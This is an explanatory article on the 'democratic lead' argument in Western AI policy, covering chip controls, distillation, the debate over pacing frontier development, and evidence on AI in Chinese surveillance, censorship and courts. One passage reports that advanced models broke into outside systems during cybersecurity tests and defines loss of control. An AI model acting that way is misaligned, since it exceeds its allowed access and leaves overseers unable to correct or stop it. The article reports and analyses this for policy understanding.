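# Authoritarian Misuse of AI as an Argument in Western AI Policy

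## The argument and its background

Western governments and AI companies often defend their policies on artificial intelligence by pointing to what authoritarian governments, above all China's, might do with it. They worry about authoritarian misuse, in which a government not answerable to free elections or independent courts uses AI to repress its people or coerce other states. The democratic lead argument is that democracies must build and keep an advantage in AI because of this danger. Politicians and executives have used the argument to justify limits on chip sales to China, bans on foreign models, faster development, lighter regulation and, since September 2026, a deliberate slowdown.

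On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on vetting the most powerful AI systems, hours before a planned White House ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that he did so because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a version of the order without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026).

### Four premises

Spelled out, the democratic lead argument has four premises:

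1. Advanced AI makes repression at home and coercion abroad much cheaper.
2. Authoritarian governments are distinctively likely to use it in these ways.
3. A lead held by democracies prevents or limits such use.
4. China is close behind, and would continue if the West slowed down.

All four appear in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei writes that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. A government with autonomous drones, and with AI that can read everyone's messages, would not face those limits. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the most serious threat because China combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. The ranking also includes democracies with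 advanced AI, less democratic countries that host large data centers, and AI companies themselves, so the essay treats authoritarian governments as a greater threat but not the only one. Amodei thinks a coalition of democracies that dominated AI could defend itself and also limit what autocracies do to their own people. The essay also argues that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI.

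The argument depends on all four premises. If AI adds little to what governments already achieve with cameras, files and informers, the danger is old and requires no special AI policy. If elected governments are just as likely to misuse the technology, a democratic lead only changes which governments pose the danger. If a lead restrains nobody, there is little reason to pursue one. If China is far behind or would stop when others stopped, democracies can keep their lead without much effort.

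Two of the premises also combine claims that could be true separately. A lead might protect Taiwan from attack without helping a dissident in Xinjiang, since police may manage with models well short of the best. China might be close behind and still be willing to slow down under an agreement, or it might be far behind and refuse to.

### Models, chips and weights

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts by training on data until the model produces useful output. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. "Frontier labs" is a common name for the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

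Compute is the computing capacity, mainly advanced chips, that developers use to train and run models. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called it "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or models to named countries or buyers. Chips are suited to such limits because they are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones. The Decoder's article on Anthropic's paper names three companies behind the democracies' hardware advantage: Nvidia, which designs the chips; TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan; and the Dutch firm ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses.

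Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are harder to contain than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut a customer off, but neither is possible once the weights are public. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described its performance as frontier-level.

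Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs neither the stronger model's weights nor the compute used to train it, so chip controls alone cannot prevent distillation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were closing the gap through distillation.

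Loss of control, unlike misuse, does not require a person or government that wants the harm. It is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Axios reports a small early sign of this risk: in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that advanced models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The risk complicates any argument for a democratic lead in AI, because AI built in democracies carries it too, and haste may make it worse.

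### How the argument took shape

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, dates American fears of losing such a race to that year. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Harsher language followed, and *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 *Wired* article. The paper distinguishes the phrase from ordinary talk of competition because it treats the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Treating China as that kind of threat brought talk of economic rivalry closer to the democratic lead argument.

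The National Security Commission on AI, an official body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. According to Transformer, it asked the government to spend more on research, raise the Pentagon's AI spending to five times its existing level, and tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

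The fullest statements of the argument all date from 2024. Situational Awareness, published in June by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a mainly military argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest humans. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of weapons research into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then matter as much as the US-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. The analogy depends on the predicted speed-up, because at the normal pace of research a lead of one to three years would be far smaller than the coalition's. Aschenbrenner thinks such an advantage could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by making it possible to locate submarines that are now undetectable.

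In the same essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that an army and police force of machines, all obedient to one dictator, would end the coups and popular revolts that were the main reasons past dictatorships did not last. He also wrote that once the CCP "wakes up", it could outbuild the United States in electricity and data centers and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He did not say that China was already racing toward superintelligence.

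Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a lead for safety reasons. With a lead of only two months, it would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but with two years it could "cash in" part of the advantage and spend, say, six months making sure that its systems were under control. A treaty with China seemed "fanciful" to him because either side could gain a decisive edge by secretly breaking it. A deal would come later, once American victory was clear, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

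Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a less militaristic version of the case in a *Washington Post* op-ed that July. According to the summary in Ma (2024), *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, Altman argued that the world would get either an AI that the United States and its allies spread widely or an authoritarian one, with "no third option". He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could force companies to hand over user data and could develop new cyberweapons. He asked for better security, much more infrastructure such as data centers and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" to cover export controls and foreign investment, and new institutions to set norms. The infrastructure and a policy for selling abroad would also help OpenAI's business.

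Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out what he calls the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for their support. The remaining adversaries would grow isolated until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. He credited roughly the same strategy to a then-forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The essay argues that democracies need the upper hand to avoid being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses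 inside authoritarian countries. The second aim depends heavily on AI services that autocracies could not block or censor, which Amodei presents as a hope. He also concedes that AI seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the talk of a race continued, but the policy changed. Transformer describes a turn toward removing regulatory barriers and selling American chips and software as widely as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the aim was that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Anthropic kept its earlier position. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it called for democracies to lead and to govern the chip supply chain. The Decoder read Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as a Cold War playbook.

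Altman returned to the theme in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a body that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. This resembles the incentive offered by the entente, although Altman now also argued that no single country should dominate AI. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* compared the two executives that month and found that they agreed on the threat, but that Altman wanted to respond by spreading American AI and Amodei by withholding the chips.

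### From the premises to a policy

That division is possible because a person can accept all four premises and still favor or oppose any of the policies that speakers defend with them. Each policy needs a further premise, and most of the disagreement is about these further premises.

The case for denying chips to China also depends on the premise that chips are a bottleneck China cannot get around on its own in the years that matter. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that chips and the tools to make them are the "single greatest bottleneck", that China is several years behind in producing the best ones in quantity, and that the critical period will probably fall within those years. Sacks and Nvidia want America to win the same race but draw the opposite conclusion. Transformer reports that Sacks has argued it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China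 to have every incentive to build its own. The two sides disagree on a factual question about how Chinese industry responds to scarcity.

The case for acceleration assumes both that faster work in the United States widens the gap with China and that the risk of losing control of AI is worth taking. Neither assumption is obviously true. To the extent that Chinese developers can distill or steal what American labs produce, every American advance helps them too. Aschenbrenner recognized this and therefore demanded locked-down labs along with the build-out of computing power.

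The case for deregulation adds that the rules would slow developers enough to affect the lead. This is the race argument, the narrower claim that regulating or slowing AI in the West would give China the advantage. Sacks holds a sweeping version of it. According to Fortune (2026), he believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation, and he sees a potentially existential race with China. But rules differ greatly in how much they would slow developers. A duty to report test results might take a few employees' time, while a licensing system could delay a release for months. Amodei fears a Chinese lead at least as much as Sacks does, but Axios reported that in July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing.

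The case for a coordinated slowdown assumes that slowing down will not forfeit the lead, either because the lead is large enough to absorb the delay or because the rival also slows under an agreement that others can check. Amodei's position on this point changed within the year. In January, Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and allowed only that chip controls might give democracies a buffer of a few years, some of which they could use to build more carefully. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was asking for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In the later essay, Amodei still gives the fear of authoritarian powers as a reason for building AI at all. Within days, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*,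 used the same fear to argue against the proposal.

### Three kinds of objection

Critics may say that one of the premises is false, that the conclusion does not follow, or that the person making the argument stands to gain from it. They often say all three at once. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" and found some critics who thought the Chinese threat was exaggerated, others who pointed to the interests of technology companies and defense contractors, and still others who warned of consequences such as militarization and the loss of cooperation on research and regulation.

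The charge of exaggeration is an objection to a premise, and evidence can settle it. Such exaggeration has a precedent. According to a source quoted by He and Heeks, American officials during the Cold War made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges the premise about the value of a lead. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.

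A critic can also accept every premise and still reject the policy, as the physicist Max Tegmark did with the entente strategy. He called it fundamentally flawed "irrespective of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences" and contrary to America's own security interests. Someone who objects in this way can fear the CCP as much as Amodei does. Bauschard raises one such worry in his essay too, asking why the United States should expect to remain in control of AI if it becomes powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

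Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

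Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs that strict chip controls hold back, says the controls serve American security. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says the controls are misguided. Both companies have an interest in what they claim, but that does not make either claim false. Determining which company is right requires looking at chip production, smuggling and what Chinese developers have done under the controls.

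A speaker's interests do affect how far to trust their word. For example, the companies that warned about distillation hold most of the records that could confirm their claims, and they would profit from restrictions on the firms they accuse. Such claims deserve less credit until an outsider has seen the evidence. Companies also pay to repeat the claims that suit them, which helps explain why some claims circulate much more than others. How often policymakers in Washington have heard a claim is therefore poor evidence for it.

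## How AI could strengthen authoritarian governments

Dictators rely on informers, censors, police and soldiers to monitor and control the population, and sometimes these people refuse. An informer can keep quiet about a neighbor, and troops can decline to fire on a crowd. Rulers spend heavily on pay, indoctrination and internal spying to prevent such refusals. According to the first premise of the democratic lead argument, AI could take over much of the work and free rulers from this dependence.

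Authoritarian rulers depend on people who can refuse orders, and AI could weaken this check in more than one way. The simplest is by lowering costs. If software reads messages for a fraction of a clerk's wage, a government can read more of them. But a cheaper police force can still refuse an order, so to remove the check, AI would have to take over so many jobs that the ruler could handpick, reward and watch the few people left. AI can also supervise enforcers who keep their jobs. An officer who skips a house search, or a prosecutor who drops a weak case, usually relies on superiors not noticing. Software that logs every task makes such quiet refusal much riskier.

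A ruler with a fully automated police force would still depend on the engineers who maintained it, and whoever controlled access to the systems could use them against the ruler. This group would be much smaller than an army and so easier to pay and watch, but a few disloyal engineers could do far more damage than a few disloyal soldiers. The ruler might escape popular revolts but face a greater risk of a palace coup.

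AI could help authoritarian governments watch people, censor them, persuade them and use force against them, and how much of this exists today varies by use.

### Watching

The most detailed account of computer-assisted policing in China concerns Xinjiang, a northwestern region where the government began a campaign of mass detention in late 2016. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there, and credible estimates of the number held in "political education" camps run up to a million. Police and other officials used a phone app connected to a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the app, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it to learn what instructions officials received through it.

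The app had officials record details such as the color of a person's car and their height to the centimeter. It treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many tools for bypassing internet blocks. The system also flagged people who used more electricity than "normal" or used a phone registered to someone else, and it prompted officers to investigate the relatives of anyone who had obtained a new phone number. Officials then decided whom to question and detain.

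This system in Xinjiang needed a great many officials, and the software did more to supervise them than to replace them. SecurityWeek lists the system's sources of information as facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones and computers over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits. Officials had to make the visits and type in the answers. The app also scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and their superiors could follow the results.

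Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to its servers, so the analysis shows what officials were ordered to do but not how often they did it or how accurate the system was. Chinese authorities said they were targeting terrorists "with precision", but the researchers called such claims wildly inaccurate because many of the flagged behaviors had no clear connection to terrorism. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), adds that early versions of the platform misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as "high risk", and that police were ordered to follow it unquestioningly.

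Surveillance systems often perform worse than their sellers promise, which is a fair objection to the claim that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments. In Xinjiang, however, the errors did not protect anyone. A government willing to detain people on slight suspicion can use a system far too inaccurate to find a few bombers. People may also grow more cautious when they cannot tell what will get them into trouble.

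In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether surveillance AI reduces unrest across China, which the Xinjiang app does not show. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020 and matched them by place and date with government purchasing records. Those records contained 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition AI companies.

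Beraja and colleagues first asked whether police buy more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This link might not be causal, for example if booming cities have both more protests and richer police departments. They therefore used only the variation in unrest due to local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, and found a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38.

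It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. The economists instead asked whether weather that usually favors unrest had a weaker effect in places that already owned more of the technology. Leaving out the controls, their model is:

unrest = β₁ × (AI stock) + β₂ × (weather) + β₃ × (weather × AI stock)

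Here "weather" means the amount of unrest that weather conditions predict, and the AI stock is what police had bought up to the previous quarter. Unrest, weather, and the AI stock are all measured in standard deviations. In the first version of the estimate, β₂ is about 0.92 and β₃ about −0.23. In a place with an average AI stock, a one-unit rise in "weather" therefore goes with 0.92 units more unrest. In a place with a stock one standard deviation above average, the increase is 0.69 units, about a quarter smaller. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

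Beraja and colleagues also checked whether well-run places both buy more technology and have fewer protests. If that explained the result, AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should show the same pattern, but it did not. Past unrest and police hiring did not explain the result either. Still, the estimate is imprecise, and in two of its four versions the reduction is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. Because the technology was not assigned at random, the places that bought the most may also differ in some way that the tests missed. The economists do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

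One study found that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This is the best evidence so far that AI replaces some of the people a ruler relies on. But the change was in new hires, and the officers at desks still had to act on the software's output.

The purchases also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first public security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years these firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, many of them for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The likely reasons are money and data, since police contracts can give a company access to street camera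 video for training its software. Spending on repression can therefore help improve the technology, which can make repression more effective.

A government that prevents protests also loses a source of information. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that news reports of local unrest help the central government learn what local officials would prefer to hide. If people stay home because cameras would identify them, Beijing may not hear about a corrupt mayor until people are much angrier. Surveillance of private messages could make up for some of this loss, but people who know that the state reads their messages will write carefully, and officials who want a good score have reason to report what their superiors hope to hear.

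Since 2023, police have begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many Chinese cities run a "city brain", a control center that combines camera footage with other data for purposes ranging from waste collection to policing. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, according to press reports quoted by Ryan and colleagues. One town in the district asked for software to monitor gatherings and raise an alarm. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain was using a DeepSeek model to help process data, and many local police departments made similar announcements that year.

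Cameras and phone trackers were already effective without language models. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police tracked down even people who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer, and visited them at home with warnings. But the police lacked the capacity to combine and interpret everything they collected. Ryan and colleagues expect language models to help mainly with this, but say city brains are still at a fairly early stage of using them.

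### Censoring

Automation has gone furthest in censorship. China requires online platforms to police their own users, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the country's largest technology companies, sell it to smaller firms. The software scans text, pictures and video and can delete banned material within seconds.

People still handle what the software has difficulty interpreting, including satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. In 2025 more than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting or supplying censors, according to Open Technology Fund figures quoted in the ASPI study. Better AI will probably reduce the need for these workers, according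 to the study.

Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market for those languages is small, so the Chinese state is paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in them. Its reasons may include loyalty as well as cost, because many of the people who read Uyghur well are themselves Uyghurs, and the state may not trust them to report on their own communities.

Language models are also a new target for censorship, because millions of people now ask them questions they once typed into a search engine. A 2025 Chinese national standard described by Ryan and colleagues requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions across 31 categories of risk. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on forbidden topics, but fewer than 5 percent of those on permitted ones. The second limit shows that the government also wants the models to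 be useful. A public set of test questions for the standard lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

Ryan and colleagues tested how such rules affect the models by showing 200 images to four Chinese models and two American ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the images concerned 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs, and the rest were controls. They asked each model to describe each image and explain its significance in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. They also tested two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, on servers run by different companies.

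How often the models answered depended heavily on who hosted them. Through Alibaba's own international service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images. On an American company's servers, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese (the script used in mainland China) and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese (the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). GLM answered nearly everything on American servers, although it often left out important details. Much of the censorship therefore comes from filters added by the hosting company, which anyone can avoid by downloading the model. Qwen's remaining refusals probably come from its training, so they would persist in a downloaded copy.

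Alibaba's filter also blocked some pictures that had nothing to do with China. Qwen answered only 85 percent of the control prompts, most of which showed protests elsewhere, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. On the American servers it answered all of them.

AI models can give evasive answers for reasons other than political censorship. ChatGPT declined to name Hu Jintao, a former president of China, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether DeepSeek's vague answers came from censorship or from the limits of a fairly small model. They also used only one form of question. None of their servers was confirmed to be in China, so the results may not match what users there see.

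Censored models could also mislead the officials who use them. An analyst who asks such a model why a town is protesting may get the party's own explanation. The government could avoid this by giving its analysts uncensored models, but then some officials could read what the party keeps from everyone else.

### Persuading

A censored model can also change what people believe by giving slanted answers. When Ryan and colleagues showed Baidu's Ernie a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, its English answer mentioned the government's persecution of the group. Its answer in Simplified Chinese included a warning to resist "the infiltration of cults". Qwen's answers about a graph of infant deaths differed more subtly. The Chinese answer emphasized famine and medical shortages during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, while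 the English answer placed more blame on government policies such as forced collectivization.

A reader who sees only the Chinese answer may not notice that anything is missing, whereas a deleted post leaves a gap. Fergus Ryan, the ASPI study's lead author, calls this "informational gaslighting" in a CIVICUS interview about China's use of AI for repression, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

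Social media feeds serve the same purpose. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to "actively spread positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies and national achievements. Platforms can also leave a critical post up but rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it.

None of this shows that people believe what they read. The ASPI tests measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers. Some users may become cynical about all such answers, and Chinese citizens who grew up with state television may be harder to fool than foreign observers expect.

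The forecasts assume AI much more powerful than today's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that it might be one or two years away, but could take considerably longer. A government with such a system could hold a separate, continuing conversation with every citizen, which no state is known to do today. It could adjust its arguments to each person and learn from their replies who was still unconvinced.

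### Judging and using force

Chinese courts also use AI. Since 2019, Shanghai has had a system called 206 that combines data from the police, prosecutors and courts. It assesses how dangerous a suspect is and advises on arrest and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that it considered more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Ryan and colleagues report that prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but not how it reached the recommendation or how accurate it was.

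A newer Shanghai system, which prosecutors began training on legal documents in 2023, also checks prosecutors' decisions. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends charges, or who prefers probation when it recommends prison, must explain why and fill out an approval form. Prosecutors who quietly spare people are one of the human checks described in the first premise, and this software makes their leniency visible to superiors.

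AI could do little to make Chinese courts harsher, because they acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and had a conviction rate of 99.7 percent. Its main effect is speed. In Anhui province, an AI system reportedly cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing cases by 50 to 70 percent. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the threats AI poses in Chinese justice differ from the old ones in degree, not in type. They also warn that both the companies selling these systems and the officials buying them have reasons to exaggerate. For example, a prison in Guangzhou reportedly had a roll-call system that flagged prisoners who looked angry, but the report does not show that the software could recognize anger.

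The use of force matters most to the argument, because a refusal to shoot can end a regime in a day. It is also the area where current AI does the least. In 2024, police in Jiujiang reported having more than 560 drones for an area of 4,200 square kilometers. They credited the drones with improving investigations and crackdowns, but the drones were doing reconnaissance, and officers are still needed to arrest any protesters that drones find.

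A more intelligent model would not by itself let a ruler do without soldiers. The powerful AI that Amodei describes has no body, although it could control existing robots and perhaps design new ones. Replacing soldiers would require large numbers of machines that can hold a street or search a building, and people or other machines to repair them. Software can spread to every police station in weeks, but building an army of robots takes factories and time. Rulers will therefore probably be able to automate the work of informers and censors well before that of soldiers.

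### Buyers abroad

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China's exports of these technologies have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

One study compared surveillance AI deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products, to separate demand for surveillance from ordinary trade ties. After this adjustment, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports did not show this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. This was not true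 of mature democracies or of China's other advanced exports. An earlier version of the study, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, notes that the buyers were especially likely to be countries that invested little in AI themselves.

The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that some governments buy Chinese surveillance AI to control their people, but much weaker evidence that the purchases help them do so. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases during unrest coincided with worse elections and other signs of democratic decline, but a government that is already cracking down may buy the technology and weaken democracy at the same time without one causing the other. Records of most of the deals come from company announcements and news reports, which do not show what the buyer did with the equipment. Anthropic's claim that the exports have enabled autocrats to stifle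 dissent more effectively goes further than this study can support.

The same data suggest that many buyers would find another seller. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States. Nearly two-thirds of the deals were with suppliers in other countries, some of them democracies. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals, although they are also richer.

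### From facial recognition to frontier models

The best measurements of AI's political effects all concern facial recognition, which is much narrower than a frontier model. It can match a face in a crowd to a name, but it cannot read a suspect's letters or write the charges. The unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020 and the export data in 2021, before language models came into wide use. Nobody can apply the one-quarter reduction in the effect of weather on unrest to language models, which work in an entirely different way.

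The studies show that governments facing unrest buy AI, and that in China it probably helped them. They also suggest that language models might add the most to police desk work. Facial recognition shifted police hiring from patrols toward this work, much of which consists of reading, comparing and summarizing, which language models do well. If the models can do it reliably, police could need fewer of the desk officers whom facial recognition made more useful.

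The cycle in which police contracts improve the technology may be weaker for frontier models. A facial-recognition company benefits directly from hours of street video, but a general language model is trained on a wide range of text, to which police files would be a small addition. Police contracts could still help companies build specialized tools from a general model, as Shanghai's prosecutors did with legal documents.

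It is also unclear how much of this work needs a frontier model. The police departments that announced new systems in 2025 were using DeepSeek, and a model that sorts reports or flags forbidden posts does not have to be the best in the world. Forecasts about replacing whole police forces do depend on much more capable AI, and the existing evidence does not show whether they are right. In Xinjiang and Shanghai, software assigned tasks to officials and tracked whether they completed them, but people still made the home visits.

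## Whether the danger is special to authoritarian states

The tools that police use in Shanghai and Xinjiang would work just as well elsewhere. A camera network can find a protester in Chicago, and a language model can sort police files under any government. The second premise of the democratic lead argument is that authoritarian governments are especially likely to use such tools against people, but the argument's supporters do not always explain why.

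The danger of AI misuse might come from the type of regime, since rulers who never face a free election have more reason to repress people and less to fear from doing so. It might also come from the capability itself, which could be too dangerous in any government's hands. A third possible source is unchecked power, which could be held by a dictator, an elected president who ignores the courts, or the head of an AI company.

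People who think the danger comes from authoritarian regimes will want democracies to have the strongest AI. Those who think it comes from the capability itself will want nobody to have it yet, and those who think it comes from unchecked power will ask who inside the leading country could refuse or reverse an order. Amodei ranks the CCP as the top threat and places democracies and AI companies further down, which combines a fear of one regime with a fear of unchecked power.

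The expected harm from a government with powerful AI depends on how likely its leaders are to abuse it, how likely anyone is to stop them, how much damage they do in the meantime, and how long the abuse lasts. The AI's capability mostly determines the damage, but the political system affects the other three factors, so authoritarian governments could be more dangerous even if every country had the same AI.

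### What elections and courts can stop

In a democracy, reporters can reveal a surveillance program, judges can order the government to end it, and voters can remove the politicians behind it. Chinese citizens can't rely on any of these checks. Their government also has far more control over the companies that build the technology. An American company can refuse to help with surveillance or censorship and go to court if the government punishes it.

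These checks can be slow. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress did not end the bulk collection until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, leaked documents about it. Still, it is hard to imagine China's legislature dismantling a police database because of a leak.

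The case also shows how much democratic checks depend on people inside the government, such as analysts who can go to a newspaper. This is a problem for the democratic lead argument, because its first premise is that AI frees rulers from depending on people to carry out their orders. The more AI replaces those people, the less a democracy can count on officials to refuse orders or leak information. Judges and voters would remain, but courts need officials to enforce their rulings.

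### Checks that stop at the border

Elections and courts mainly protect a country's own people. In September 2025 an Associated Press investigation, based mostly on leaked emails and confidential documents, found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system over a quarter of a century. The companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings in Congress and the press that the buyers were using it against dissidents and minorities.

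For example, the Associated Press reported that IBM's agents in China sold police in Xinjiang its i2 software, which helps police find connections between people. It also reported that a former agent, Landasoft, later copied the software to build a predictive policing platform used in the crackdown there. IBM said it did not know of anyone abusing its older systems.

American reporters and legislators were free to object to the sales, but the people who suffered from them could not vote in American elections. The investigation is therefore evidence against the idea that technology is safe because a democracy controls it. It does not show that the two governments are equally dangerous, since Chinese officials chose whom to detain. Stopping American sales today would also have less effect than stopping them earlier, because Chinese companies have become leading exporters of surveillance AI.

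*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply in the magazine Current Affairs to Amodei's January 2026 essay, makes a broader objection. It argues that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others. Amodei himself writes that the people most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression by the CCP are the Chinese. The article argues that anyone worried about new weapons should ask which countries are aggressive, and that the United States is far worse than China by that standard. It cites the Vietnam War, the wars after 2001 and, more recently, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland.

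Current Affairs also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack, so the other arms itself in response. An alliance of democracies built to contain China might produce the hostility it was meant to prevent.

One reply is that repression is a grave harm even if it never crosses a border. That is a reason to want to help the Chinese people, but it does not show that China threatens the United States. A better reply is that a country's internal order affects how it behaves abroad. A ruler who controls the press can hide the deaths and expense of a war, and one who punishes dissent may never hear that the war is a mistake. Established democracies have also rarely fought one another.

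Democracies rarely fight each other, but they have often fought other countries, so their record would reassure Canada more than Venezuela. Voters may tolerate a war whose victims are all foreign, just as they tolerated the sales to Chinese police.

The magazine's comparison also has a weakness, because China has had much less opportunity than the United States to use force far from home. The United States has had the world's strongest military for decades, and its record shows what one democracy did with that advantage. China's relative restraint may be poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead in AI. It already claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Current Affairs is right that repression at home does not prove a threat abroad, but it goes too far in calling China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor on the global stage".

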